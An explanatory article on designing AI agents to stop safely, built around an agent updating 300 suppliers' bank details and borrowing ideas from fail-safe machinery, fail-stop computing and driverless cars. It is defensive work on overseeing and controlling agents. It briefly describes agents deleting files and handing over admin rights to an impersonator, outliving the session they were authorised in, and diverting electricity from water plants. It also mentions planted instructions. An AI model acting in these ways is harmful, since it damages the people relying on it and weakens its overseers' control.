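# How autonomous agents stop safely: expiring authority, declared target states and handover to a person

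## What does it mean for an agent to stop safely?

An autonomous agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions on other systems, such as reading files, changing records, sending messages and placing orders. Most current agents use a large language model to choose the next action. An agent can stop partway through a job because a person orders it to, its permission runs out or something breaks. A safe stop leaves the job in a state where someone can tell what the agent did and did not do, no further changes arrive unannounced, and the unfinished work does no serious harm while it waits.

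*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares agents to older machines that people have had to learn to stop. An escalator has a button that anyone may press, and pressing it is generally safe. Operators cannot safely stop a chemical plant that way, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and an abrupt halt may let them escape. Instead, they shut the plant down in a set order, to a condition that engineers defined beforehand. An agent is more like the plant because, as Perez notes, it leaves behind tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them.

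### The terms

An agent differs from other software by working in a loop. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes a system that observes its surroundings, chooses an action in pursuit of a goal, acts, and lets the outcome influence its next choice. A script that copies 300 values from one table to another is not an agent, because it never revises its behaviour. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed products, also requires write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools. An agent's ability to choose its own steps and its write access both make stopping harder. Nobody can list in advance everything it will have done by a given time, and the changes it has made remain after it stops.

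A language model by itself only produces text. Some of that text is a request, for example to send an e-mail, which a surrounding program called a harness carries out. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) says the harness also controls what the model may do without asking and what happens when a person presses Stop. Perez concludes from this division that people can halt the harness, which is conventional software, by conventional means such as revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

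An *external effect* is a change the agent makes outside itself, such as a payment, a sent message or an altered record. Developers often save copies of an agent's internal state, known as checkpoints, so that they can restore it after a failure. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of such rollbacks, notes that payment systems, mailboxes and databases generally do not roll back with the agent. If an agent is restored to its nine o'clock checkpoint, the e-mails it sent at ten are still in the recipients' inboxes.

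The *commit point* is the moment after which the agent can no longer withhold an external effect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places it where the tool cannot take the action back on its own, such as when the agent hands off an e-mail for delivery or makes the request that captures a payment. Earlier computation and requests for approval do not count as the effect. After the commit point, stopping the agent cannot undo the effect. The only remedy is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as refunding a payment.

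A *safe state* is a condition in which people can leave a system for a stated length of time without unacceptable harm. The definition includes a length of time because few conditions stay harmless for ever (a full freezer with the power off is fine for some hours). The EU AI Act requires that a person be able to bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez observes that the requirement rarely comes with enough detail to settle what counts as one. A *designed stop state* is a safe state that somebody chose in advance for an interrupted task to end in.

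### Three hundred suppliers

A company has collected new bank details for 300 suppliers and gives an agent the job of entering them. The agent first places a hold on payments to these suppliers, so that no money leaves while the records are half changed. It then rewrites the records one by one, checks them against the source list and releases the hold. The hold, the 300 changed records and the release are 302 external effects. They are not equally serious, because a wrong account number only has to be corrected while the hold is in place, but can send money to a stranger after the release.

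The agent stops after 180 records.

In the worst case, the machine running the harness crashes and loses the only account of progress, which was in its memory. The database contains 180 new records and 120 old ones, but nobody knows those figures, so somebody must compare all 300 with the source list. This may be necessary even if there is a saved checkpoint. *Resume Means Resume* (2026), which examined how agent frameworks (the ready-made software from which developers build harnesses) restart interrupted work, concludes that checkpointing gives no assurance about completed effects. The company might run the whole job again, which would be harmless here because writing the same account number twice changes nothing. If the job had been 300 payments, a second run would have paid 180 suppliers twice. Under Joshi's rule, the harness logs each action that has side effects before starting it,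 and after a crash marks any action without a result "outcome unknown, check before repeating". If the agent works through the records one at a time, only record 181 would then be in doubt.

With a bare halt, somebody presses Stop, the harness exits with 180 updates logged as finished, and nobody checks whether the hold on payments is still in force. The harness may have run a clean-up routine that releases whatever the program had locked, or the hold may have had its own time limit. If the hold is gone, tonight's payment run sends money to 180 new accounts and 120 old ones, and some of the old ones may be closed or controlled by the wrong people. If it is still there, 300 suppliers go unpaid, and the clerk who takes their calls finds a block with no explanation. *Designing for Partial Completion*, a practitioner's article on tianpan.co, describes the same kind of failure in travel booking,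 where an agent books a flight, fails to find a hotel and leaves the traveller with half an itinerary and no clear way to finish it.

With a designed stop, payments are on hold, and a named person in the accounts department has received a list showing which 180 records are new and which 120 are old. The job is no nearer completion than in the other two endings, and nobody has decided whether to finish it or undo it. That decision can wait until morning because no money moves in the meantime. It cannot wait indefinitely, because invoices fall due and a hold placed on Tuesday may put the company in breach of contract by Friday. The message to the accounts department should therefore include the last date on which the hold is safe.

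Whether a state is safe also depends on facts outside the agent. If every old account stays open for another month and still belongs to the right supplier, a mixture of old and new records does little damage even with the hold off. If the company is replacing the details because a fraudster altered some of them, the same mixture is dangerous from the first payment. Nothing in the harness distinguishes these cases, so somebody who knows the business has to choose the stop state.

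### Four questions inside the word "stopped"

A report that an agent "has stopped" may mean that its process has ended, that its permission to act has ended, that its actions can have no further effects, or that whatever it left behind is safe to leave as it is. People tend to assume all four, but any one can be true while the others are false.

Determining whether an agent's process has ended can be difficult, because an agent runs in several places at once and different firms usually control them. Perez lists six places where someone might halt it: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them and the power supply. Each of these halts is only partial. If the model stops producing output, the program may still carry out instructions it already has. If someone shuts down the program's server, the program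 can start again elsewhere. Cutting the power stops the local machine, but it may corrupt the logs that investigators need, and it does not undo earlier external effects.

Whether an agent has stopped safely depends partly on whether its permission has ended. Permission here means what other systems will accept from the agent, and it commonly outlasts the process. After the crash in the supplier example, the agent's database credentials still work, so a restarted copy could carry on without anyone renewing consent. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, raise the related case of agents that outlive the user session in which they were authorised, and ask organisations to decide whether the credentials then expire, transfer or need fresh authorisation. Permission can also end while the agent's computation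 is still useful. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026), a paper about the servers that run models for agents, defines authority as permission for output or state updates to affect the application. When a user changes the plan mid-task, the server should revoke the old plan's authority at once, even though some of its computation is worth keeping for the new one. A lease, meaning permission that ends at a set time unless someone renews it, can end an agent's authority without anyone having to act, even if the process is still running.

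Whether an agent has stopped safely depends partly on whether any of its effects can still arrive. Suppose the agent sent the update for supplier 181 just before the halt, and the update is waiting in a queue. A minute later the database applies it, and the accounts department's list is now wrong by one. That is a nuisance, but a late release of the hold would be much worse. As Khan puts it, the ordinary expectation is that once the caller has observed a cancellation or a timeout, no further effect of that run lands. Joshi's own harness broke this expectation. In all three tries, a keyboard interrupt during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its side effect. Three tries on one harness don't show how common the fault is, but they do show that work can end half a minute after the "aborted" message appears.

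The stop controls in some widely used software don't guarantee that all work will stop. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing groups of agents, compares these controls in several products. In A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, the system attempts a cancellation "but success is not guaranteed". In LangGraph, a framework for building agents, cancelling a run stops the worker executing it, but a tool call may already have started.

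Whether it is safe to leave things as they are after an agent stops depends on the state of the world far more than on the state of the agent. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants. Capacity takes days to return, and the population has no other supply in the meantime. The supplier example has the same problem on a smaller scale. The agent's process has ended, its credentials no longer work and its queue is empty, but the hold was lifted an hour ago with 120 old accounts still on file.

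Applied to the three endings, the questions give these answers:

| | Crash without a record | Bare halt | Designed stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the process ended? | Yes, until something restarts it | Yes, as far as the harness reports | Yes |
| Has its permission ended? | No, the credentials still work | Only if somebody also revoked them | Yes, by revocation or expiry |
| Can any effect still arrive? | Unknown | Possibly, if a request was in transit | No, the receiving systems refuse late requests |
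| Is what remains safe to leave? | Unknown until someone checks the hold and 300 records | Depends on the hold, which nobody has checked | Yes, until a stated date |

Besides a list and a message, the last column requires that the permission end and that late requests be refused. Otherwise, the list of 180 and 120 would be accurate only when it was written.

### What sets a stop off

Joshi's list of ways a run can end includes finishing, a person pressing Stop, a step limit (about 100 in Joshi's harness), a spending cap, a final failure and a safety stop. Joshi wants the harness to record exactly one reason for every ending, because otherwise a run that finished looks the same as one that died. Four kinds of trigger are enough for designing a stop state.

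An order to stop comes from a person or from software acting for one, which raises the question of who may give it. Perez cites an agent that stopped on request and, in this case, was wrong to do so. A stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's, so the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

An agent's authority can expire through a time limit, a step limit, a budget or a lease. Expiry works even if nobody notices a problem. The designer knows that it will happen, but not which supplier the agent will be dealing with at the time.

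Detected faults include a crash, a lost connection, a database that rejects changes and an alarm from a monitoring program. They also include missing permissions, as when an agent starts a task with a reasonable set of permissions and then reaches a step that needs credentials it lacks (tianpan.co).

When an agent stops because of its own doubt, the model outputs a request for help instead of the next action. For example, Supplier 181 might have sent two different sets of bank details a week apart, with nothing on file to show which is genuine. Casper and colleagues cite measurements by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which deployed agents checked in with people more often as tasks grew more complex.

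The triggers differ most in how much the agent can still do afterwards. An agent that halts over a doubtful record still works and has not yet reached the commit point, so it can write the list and send the message itself. An order or an expiry may leave time to finish the current record. A crash leaves no time, so a stop state that depends on a closing action by the agent will be missing. In the supplier task, the hold therefore has to be in place before the first record changes, and the payment system has to keep it in force with no agent running. The log has to survive the loss of the agent's machine, and something other than the agent has to detect that the agent has stopped responding and tell the accounts department. Process plants commonly work on the same principle, which engineers call fail-safe. In the configuration Perez describes, a loss of power or signal itself drives the process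 towards its safe state.

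## What do fail-safe and fail-stop mean in engineering?

Fail-safe design ensures that a failure leaves a machine or plant in a safe condition, while fail-stop design limits the harm a failing computer can do to other computers that depend on it. Both ideas long predate AI agents, and the supplier task needs both. The hold on payments should be fail-safe, so that it stays in force when the agent crashes. Ideally the agent would be fail-stop, meaning that it would halt before a wrong account number reached the database and other programs could tell that it had halted. A competent team can build the hold, but a fail-stop agent is much harder to build because of how fail-stop computers catch their own errors.

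### Machines that stop when a signal is missing

On a train with automatic air brakes, a pipe full of compressed air runs the length of the train, and each carriage has its own reservoir of air and a valve. While the pressure in the pipe is high, the valve keeps the brakes off and the reservoir full. When the pressure falls, the valve lets air from the reservoir into a cylinder that applies the brakes. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. If the train breaks in two, the hose between the carriages tears open, the pressure drops in both halves, and both halves stop without anyone touching a control. In the older "straight" air brake, the driver sent air down the pipe to apply the brakes, so a torn hose left the train without brakes.

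The automatic brake works because each carriage stores the energy for stopping in advance and the train needs a continuous signal to keep running. Protective circuits in factories use electric current the same way. A relay keeps a machine's power contacts closed only while current flows through a loop of wire that passes through the guard doors and emergency buttons. Opening a door, cutting the wire or losing the supply interrupts the current, and the motor loses power. A driver's dead-man control, which brakes the train when the driver lets go, works on the same principle. Pilz, a maker of safety controls, says engineers design today's functional safety controls with removal of power as the safe state.

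No fail-safe design covers every failure. If somebody closes the wrong valve between two carriages, the pipe behind it stays under pressure and the rear brakes never receive the driver's command. Relay contacts can weld shut, which is why designers often put two relays in series. The air in the reservoirs eventually leaks away, so a parked train needs hand brakes. "Fail-safe" therefore means that a system reaches a safe state after the particular failures its designers considered, and stays there for a limited time.

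Shutting down may also be safe only because something else keeps running. *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (Lala and Harper, 1994) describes jet engines with two control computers each. If one computer fails, the engine shuts down in flight. Airlines can accept this because the aircraft has other engines and because these shutdowns must not exceed about one per million flight hours per engine.

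In the supplier task, the equivalent design choice is what the payment system does when no message arrives. If it pays every supplier except those with a hold on them, the money goes out when the agent fails to place the hold or a clean-up routine deletes it. Suppose instead that the system pays a supplier only if the record carries a mark showing that someone checked it after its last change. If the agent crashes between changing a record and checking it, the record stays unmarked and the supplier goes unpaid until somebody looks. The mark has the same function as the air pressure. A record could still be marked when nobody really checked it, which is the equivalent of the welded contact, but a missing mark is no longer dangerous. The drawback is that harmless faults cause more late payments.

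### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. A manual from the motor maker JVL summarises the categories, and each has a fairly exact counterpart for an agent.

| Stop category | On a machine | On the agent changing bank details |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the actuators goes off at once | Something outside the agent revokes its credentials and closes its connections, in the middle of a record if need be |
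| 1 | The controls bring the machine to a stop under power, and then the power goes off | The harness starts no new record, finishes the current one, writes the list of changed and unchanged records, and then loses its credentials |
| 2 | The controls bring the machine to a stop, and the power stays on | The agent pauses before record 181 with its credentials and working memory intact |

This power goes to the actuators, the parts that move things, not to the computer that controls them. A glossary by the equipment maker Schneider Electric equates category 0 with "safe torque off", a function that keeps force-producing power from the motor. An agent's actuators are its tools and the credentials that make other systems accept its requests. Killing the agent's process while its credentials remain valid is like switching off the controller while the motor still has power.

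Category 0 is formally an "uncontrolled stop", and a saw blade keeps spinning after its motor loses power. An agent's actions can similarly continue after a stop, through requests already waiting in a queue or a command that keeps running after an abort, as in Joshi's harness. Revoking the agent's credentials does not stop a request that a queue has already accepted, unless the receiving system checks again before acting.

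A category 1 stop needs a time limit. *Stop Category*, a page by the sensor maker wenglor, describes it as a controlled shutdown in which the power is disconnected after a delay. For an agent, a clock outside the agent should time the delay, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misunderstand an instruction to wrap up. If the agent has not produced the list within, say, two minutes, its credentials are revoked anyway, and the controlled stop becomes a category 0 stop. An orderly stop can fail at any point, so the team also has to design for that failure and keep a log good enough for somebody else to write the list.

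According to the same wenglor page, categories 0 and 1 may be used in the event of danger, while category 2 is reserved for changes of operating mode. For an agent, a pause that leaves its credentials active is a category 2 stop. This is reasonable if supplier 181 has sent two sets of bank details and the agent is waiting for a clerk to say which is genuine, because nothing is wrong with the agent. If a monitoring program detects signs that somebody may have planted instructions in a supplier's document, such a pause is not enough, because the agent still holds everything it would need to do damage.

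Cutting power is not always the best response to a fault. Pilz warns that a hard stop can create further hazards, which the risk analysis has to consider. As an addition to power removal, the German electrical industry association ZVEI proposes letting a machine run for a limited time after certain defined faults, in a degraded condition that its documentation describes. Similarly, an agent that loses contact with its monitoring program could lose permission to change any account but keep permission to read records and write its report for ten minutes. This would often leave a better record than an instant cut-off, provided that another system enforces both limits.

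### The meaning of "safe state" in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety that depends on electronic and programmable systems. It and the more specialised standards that follow it define a safe state as the state of the equipment when safety is achieved. Schneider Electric quotes the version for process plants as "State of the process when safety is achieved", and the version for motor drives differs only in naming the drive.

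These terms depend on what "safety" means. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, gives the standard's definition as "freedom from unacceptable risk", where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and society's values determine what is acceptable. He objects that this definition would make German roads safe, since Germans kept driving while more than 5,000 people a year died on them, and that it doesn't specify who accepts the risk. Both objections are fair, but the definition does show that calling a state safe involves a decision about tolerable risk, which a person has to make because engineers cannot determine it from the machine alone.

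The standard also distinguishes the equipment under control from the system that controls it, and the safe state is a state of the equipment. In the supplier task, the agent and its harness are the control system, and the supplier records and payment run are the equipment, so a message that the agent has exited describes only the control system.

IEC 61508 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, including when it results indirectly from damage to property or the environment, so money sent to a stranger does not count. Ladkin points out that a scrapped airliner does not count either if everybody walks away, as happened after an Airbus overran the runway at Quito in 2007. The company therefore cannot simply apply the standard to its accounts department, but it can borrow the order of work, in which designers list the dangerous ways to fail before they design anything in detail.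 In Ladkin's example of a car, an engine that cuts out on starting is a nuisance, while a wheel that comes off at speed is a dangerous failure. In the supplier task, an agent that halts at record 181 is likewise a nuisance, and a payment to a fraudster's account is a dangerous failure.

The standard counts a fault that makes a safety function more likely to trip unnecessarily as a "safe failure", because the fault only pushes the equipment towards its safe state. This works for a press that stops too often, but a hold on payments that trips by mistake every week is not safe for a supplier who has wages to pay.

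IEC is still deciding how its 61508 standard should treat AI. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the second edition as published and gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. Draft scope text on the website of BSI, the British standards body, sorts AI software into technology classes. The standard would apply to class I without additions, and to class II with additional requirements from another document.

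### Fail-stop computers

A machine that has lost power is at least visibly not working. A faulty computer can go on producing output, and other computers may act on it. Richard Schlichting and Fred Schneider addressed this in *Fail-Stop Processors* (1983), where they proposed building reliable systems out of processors with unusually well-behaved failures. Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984), gives three properties that define such a processor:

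- It halts instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see.
- Any other processor can find out that it has halted.
- Part of its storage survives any failure, and every other processor can read that part.

The halt protects other processors from bad data, but it doesn't finish the work. Before another processor can take over, it has to detect the halt and read how far the job had got from somewhere other than the failed processor's working memory, which is lost. For the agent that stopped after 180 records, these properties would mean that record 181 never received a wrong value, that the accounts department's system detected the halt, and that the list of 180 records survived the loss of the machine.

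Real processors have none of these properties, as Schneider says plainly, and no finite amount of hardware can provide them perfectly, because enough simultaneous failures would disable whatever does the checking. He therefore builds an approximation that behaves correctly as long as no more than *k* of its components fail. It consists of two groups of processes:

- *k* + 1 program processes, each on its own processor, all running the same program;
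- 2*k* + 1 storage processes, each on a different processor, all holding a copy of the protected storage.

Surviving one failure (*k* = 1) this way takes five processors, two for the program and three for the storage. In general, the two groups add up to (*k* + 1) + (2*k* + 1) = 3*k* + 2, but Schneider gives the total as 3*k* + 1, one fewer.

 The difference looks like a slip in the paper and does not affect the method.

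All communication with the outside goes through the protected storage, so an error can escape only when the program writes to it, and the construction checks for errors at that point. For example, when *k* = 1, the two program processes each work out the new account number for supplier 181.

1. Each program process sends its write request to all three storage processes. It uses a Byzantine agreement protocol, a procedure by which the working recipients settle on the same message even if a faulty sender tells them different things.
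2. Each storage process waits for a fixed time, long enough for the matching request from the other program process to arrive. The program processes have synchronised clocks, so matching requests carry the same time.
3. Each storage process then checks that it has exactly one request from each program process and that the requests are identical. If so, it writes the value.
4. If a request is missing or the two differ, it writes nothing. It sets a stored variable called *failed* to true and sends "halt" to both program processes, which obey once at least *k* + 1 storage processes (here two) have sent the order.
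5. Another processor that wants to know what happened asks all three storage processes and accepts an answer that at least two of them give. It can read *failed* in this way, and also the 180 finished records.

The two groups differ in size because the program processes only have to reveal an error, while the storage has to keep giving correct answers after the failure. With *k* + 1 program processes and at most *k* faulty, at least one is right, so they can never all agree on a wrong value. Any disagreement stops them all, so there is no need to identify which one is right. With 2*k* + 1 copies of the storage and at most *k* faulty, the *k* + 1 good copies are still a majority.

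A system that needs *N* such units to do its work and must survive *k* failures needs *N* + *k* of them. Schneider reduces the number of processors required by letting one processor host the storage processes of several units. If each storage processor can host *S* of these processes, the total is (*N* + *k*)(*k* + 1) + ⌈(*N* + *k*)/*S*⌉(2*k* + 1) processors, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With *N* = 10, *k* = 1 and *S* = 11, that makes 22 + 3 = 25. The main alternative runs every program on 2*k* + 1 processors and takes the majority result, which hides failures and never halts. It would need 30 processors here, but it has less delay when something fails, so it is better suited to work with tight deadlines. Schneider thought his construction might be too expensive for all but the most demanding applications.

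The guarantee also requires that messages arrive uncorrupted, that recipients can verify who sent them, and that the processors fail independently. If *k* + 1 processors fail together, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Failing silently and failing fast

Without the *failed* variable, a halt can be hard to recognise. Kangasharju's lecture slides, *Distributed Systems*, distinguish fail-stop crashes, which others can detect, from fail-silent ones, where a server only seems to have crashed. A fail-silent component stops answering rather than giving wrong answers, so an outside observer can't tell whether it has crashed or is just slow.

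Programmers usually use a timeout to decide whether a component has halted, treating it as dead if it has not replied within, say, 30 seconds. Schneider notes that this is sound only if the clocks agree. Otherwise one processor may treat a third as halted while another treats it as running, which can be disastrous if it is still running. Agents make the problem worse because their pauses vary so much in length. An agent may still be waiting for a long model response when the monitor marks it as dead and starts a replacement at record 181. Two agents are then changing supplier records, each with valid credentials.

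*Fail-fast* is a more practical relative of fail-stop. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985), who worked at Tandem, a maker of computers for customers who could not tolerate outages, uses the term for a module that either works properly or stops. In his account, a fail-fast program routinely checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, and if it finds an error, it signals the failure and stops. This does not require a second copy, but it misses errors that no check covers. Writers often use fail-fast and fail-stop interchangeably, as Schneider does for Tandem's hardware, so it helps to check which mechanism a product uses.

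Gray argued for stopping early because he conjectured that most bugs that survive testing depend on a rare coincidence of timing or load, so the same operation will succeed on a second try. He called these Heisenbugs, and called bugs that fail every time Bohrbugs. In the error logs of several dozen systems, he found 132 software faults in one printing component, and only one was a Bohrbug. So Tandem paired each fail-fast process with a backup that took over and tried again. One component from one manufacturer is weak evidence for software in general, and Gray said he would have liked better numbers.

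A backup that takes over in the middle of a job may find work half-finished. Gray's remedy was the transaction, a group of operations that either all take effect or none do. The system undoes whatever the failed process left incomplete, and the backup starts that transaction again from its input. If each supplier had its own transaction, a crash during record 181 would leave that record with either its old details or its new ones, not a mix. If one transaction covered all 300 suppliers, the system would restore the old details for all of them. The records would be consistent, but this would be a poor result if the company was changing them because a fraudster had altered some.

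### Software with no clean shutdown

Software that can survive a crash may not need any other way to stop. Candea and Fox (2003) argue this for internet services in *Crash-Only Software* and summarize it as "stop=crash" and "start=recover". They argue that nobody can build a system that never crashes, so software must be able to recover from a crash. A separate clean shutdown then adds code, and with it bugs, to do what recovery must do anyway. Developers mostly keep clean shutdowns for speed. For example, a file system runs faster if it holds changes in memory, but it then needs a chance to write them out before it stops.

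In the paper's informal tests, restarting took longer after a clean shutdown than after a crash. Windows XP took 61 seconds after a clean shutdown and 48 after a crash, and a Red Hat Linux system took 104 and 75. A better argument for crash-only programs is that they run their recovery code at every start. In ordinary software, that code handles rare events that are hard to reproduce in testing, so it tends to be unreliable.

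Candea and Fox also put the off switch outside the component, so that stopping it uses none of its own code. Their example is the Unix command `kill -9`, which ends a process without giving it a chance to respond. The external off switch is probably the paper's most useful idea for agents, because a stop that relies on the model to understand the request, agree with it and clean up properly may fail if the model is what has gone wrong.

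This approach requires rules for everything around the component. Important data must be kept in dedicated stores that themselves survive crashes. Every interaction needs a timeout, and components hold resources only on leases. Each request must include the information another copy of the component would need to continue it, a time after which it is no longer valid, and whether it is *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. An early prototype completed 78% more client requests under injected faults than a version that did not restart its components in this way.

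This scheme works well for the supplier records, since a new process can repeat the doubtful update and go on, but it doesn't work for payments. For operations that are not idempotent, Candea and Fox suggest rolling back, compensating, or tolerating the inconsistency that a retry may cause. Nobody can roll back a transfer once the bank has sent it. Compensating requires knowing that the transfer happened, which may not be known after a crash. Tolerating the inconsistency means accepting an occasional second payment to a supplier, a business decision that few finance directors would make.

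Repeating a payment request is harmless if every request carries a unique number and the bank refuses numbers it has already processed. Candea and Fox mention sequence numbers for this purpose. This is only a partial solution, because the agent can then crash safely only if the bank makes that check. Candea and Fox also restricted their proposal to systems inside one data centre and one organisation, with mostly idempotent requests and relatively short tasks. An agent that sends e-mails and pays invoices across several companies is outside all of those limits.

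A stopped agent may also never start again. Crash-only design leaves cleanup to the recovery process, which is fine for a web server that restarts within seconds. But if somebody stops the supplier agent because they no longer trust it, nobody restarts it, and the payment hold stays in place with no explanation. The company still needs the cleanup, but a small conventional program can do it instead of the agent. After every stop, orderly or not, the program can read the log and the database, list the new and old records, and send the list to the accounts department. This keeps the best part of the crash-only argument, which is having a single cleanup path that is used regularly. An orderly stop by the agent just leaves the program fewer doubtful records to sort out.

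### Applying fail-stop to an AI agent

Two of Schneider's three properties are fairly easy to provide for agents. Ordinary software can keep the log on storage that survives the loss of the agent's machine, and can publish a reliable record that the agent's run has ended, regardless of how the language model behaves. The third property, halting before an error becomes visible, is harder because something has to recognise the error.

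In Schneider's construction, an error is a departure from the program. Every working copy would produce the same value, so a different value shows a fault. If a fraudster sends the company a convincing letter with new bank details for supplier 181, the agent may enter them even though the processors worked, the model computed what its weights and input determine, and the harness passed on the request correctly. There is then no fault inside the system for a fail-stop mechanism to detect. Candea and Fox also exclude data errors from their proposal, and suggest replication to turn such errors into clean stops. Replication would not help against the letter, because each copy would read the same one.

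Fail-fast checks catch more bad decisions because they test a request against facts from elsewhere. Most international account numbers contain check digits that expose typing errors. The harness can refuse to change a supplier who is not on the list of 300, or to enter a number that differs from the source list. It can also require a telephone call to the supplier on a number already on file. Each check catches one kind of bad decision, but none catches a source list that was wrong from the start. The checks work only if every external effect passes through them, as every write in Schneider's design passes through the storage processes. An agent with a second route to the outside, such as a general-purpose browser, can bypass them.

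The first obstacle to running several copies of the agent and letting them vote is that a language model commonly words its answers to the same question differently, so an exact comparison would halt the job over trivial differences. Lala and Harper report a similar problem with the F-16 fighter, which used four loosely synchronised flight-control channels whose outputs agreed only approximately. They say its developers had considerable trouble deciding how much disagreement to allow, because thresholds that were too tight gave the pilot false alarms and thresholds that were too loose missed real faults. Comparison is easier when the agent's output has a strict form. Two copies may explain themselves differently and still request the same account number for supplier 181, and the harness can compare the numbers exactly.

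Shared errors are the more serious obstacle. Gray noted that two processes running the same program in lockstep will hit any programming bug together and fail in the same way. Lala and Harper call the general problem *common-mode failure*, where several copies fail almost at once, generally from a single cause. They describe it as the dominant cause of failure in correctly designed redundant computers, and redundancy offers little or no protection against it. Copies of one language model have the same weights and training and, in this task, read the same documents, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

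Suppose an agent enters a wrong account number in 1% of records, or three in 300. If two copies err independently, both will be wrong on only 0.01% of records, or 0.03 in 300, and comparing their entries will miss the error only if both chose the same wrong number. But if half of the errors are ones that every copy makes in the same way, errors in about 0.5% of records, or 1.5 in 300, will go undetected, whether there are two copies or ten. Extra copies help catch independent errors but not shared ones, so the useful quantity to measure is the fraction of errors that are shared for the particular model and task.

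Aerospace engineers respond by making the copies different. The Space Shuttle had four primary computers and a fifth with identical hardware, which ran software written independently by a separate team and could bring the vehicle home. The Boeing 777's designers planned to use three kinds of processor, each programmed in a different language, but later reduced the languages to one and considered using different compilers. A company could have a model from another developer check the first agent's work, though the two models may have learned from much of the same text, and both would be reading the fraudster's letter. A telephone call to the supplier is a cruder check, but it does not rely on the letter.

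## What if standing still is itself dangerous?

Fail-safe design is easiest when a machine, such as a press, is harmless with its power off. But an aircraft without power starts to descend, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway can kill the people behind it. Designers of such machines also have to decide where the machine should come to rest, how it gets there and how long it can stay. The same problem arises with an agent that runs something other people depend on, such as a company's daily payments.

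### Where a driverless car should stop

Car engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state in which an interrupted trip should end. SAE International (2021), in its J3016 vocabulary of automated driving, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that a person or the driving system may bring a vehicle to in order to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. At J3016's Level 3, the car drives itself but may ask a person to take over, and that person is responsible for reaching the minimal risk condition. At Level 4, the system has to reach it by itself.

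The car gets there by performing a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), an international standard, describes a straight stop and an in-lane stop as the simplest types, while others end on the road shoulder. The driving system chooses one based on the car's condition and the surrounding traffic. It should stop in the safest way it can, which is often not the fastest, and it may break traffic rules to do so. Once the manoeuvre begins, the system cannot return to normal driving by itself, so a car with an intermittent fault doesn't keep stopping and setting off again.

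The right stop depends on the surroundings. In an example from BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a motorway car with a minor sensor fault might steer to the hard shoulder and slow gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might halt at once. It also depends on how long the vehicle will stay there, although J3016's definition sets no time limit. A car on the hard shoulder is reasonably safe for the half hour a recovery truck needs, but much less safe if it stays there overnight in fog.

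In a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, described a gap in J3016's definition of the minimal risk condition. The definition lets the condition vary with the failure, so a badly designed car that can only stop in its lane meets it whenever it does. Smith would separate the *attainable* condition, the best this driving system can manage now, from the *expected* condition, the best a working system could manage with the same vehicle on the same road. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane, because no driver could reach the shoulder. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, a stop in the lane may still be the best the system can do, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, so the system has failed.

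Regulators have not closed this gap. SAE's *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), which proposes amending a draft UN regulation on automated driving, notes that the draft neither defined an unsafe place nor required a report when a car reached its minimal risk condition (MRC) in one.

A team that builds agents can make the same mistake. If it defines its stop state as whatever the harness already does on exit, every exit will count as safe. The team should first decide what the business needs after a stop, then check whether the harness can deliver it.

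### Systems that have to keep working

A *fail-operational* system keeps doing its job after a failure, perhaps with less capability. If one part of a fail-operational automatic landing system breaks close to the ground, the remaining parts complete the landing. A *fail-passive* landing system instead disconnects without upsetting the aircraft's path, and the pilot has to take over. The majority voting that Schneider compared with his fail-stop construction is also fail-operational.

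Many of these systems only have to last until they reach a safe state. In one of SAE International's examples, a car that loses its main electrical supply uses a backup to reach a minimal risk condition. The backup needs only enough energy for that manoeuvre. The designers may also limit the car's speed or steering on the way, a restriction known as limp-home mode.

A space probe has nowhere safe to stop, and nobody can go out to repair it. When its onboard computer detects a serious fault, the probe enters *safe mode*. It stops its observations and switches off its scientific instruments and other nonessential equipment. Safe mode depends on the power supply, heating, radio and orientation control, which keep running. A solar-powered probe turns its panels towards the Sun. The probe then sends a simple signal and waits for engineers on Earth. Often, a timer makes it try other ways to restore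 contact if no command arrives.

Even safe mode is the wrong response at some moments. On 4 July 2015, ten days before the Pluto flyby, the main computer on NASA's New Horizons probe became overloaded. The probe switched to its backup computer and entered safe mode, and observations resumed three days later. A radio signal took about four and a half hours to reach Earth, and with a similar wait during the flyby, the mission would have lost observations it could never repeat. So for the flyby period, the team had programmed the probe to handle a fault itself and return to its timetable.

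Drones have *lost-link procedures* for when the radio connection to the pilot fails. After a set delay, the aircraft follows instructions the operator chose before take-off, such as holding its position, returning to its starting point or landing where it is. Returning requires a position fix, enough battery and a height that clears the buildings on the way, and it is a poor choice if the drone took off from a boat that has since moved. Holding position helps if the link may soon recover, but hovering uses up the battery. In the United States, a drone with a transponder can broadcast the code 7400 to tell air traffic controllers that it has lost its link. None of these procedures requires anyone to answer the drone, and the lack of such a procedure caused much of the trouble in San Francisco.

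### The San Francisco blackout

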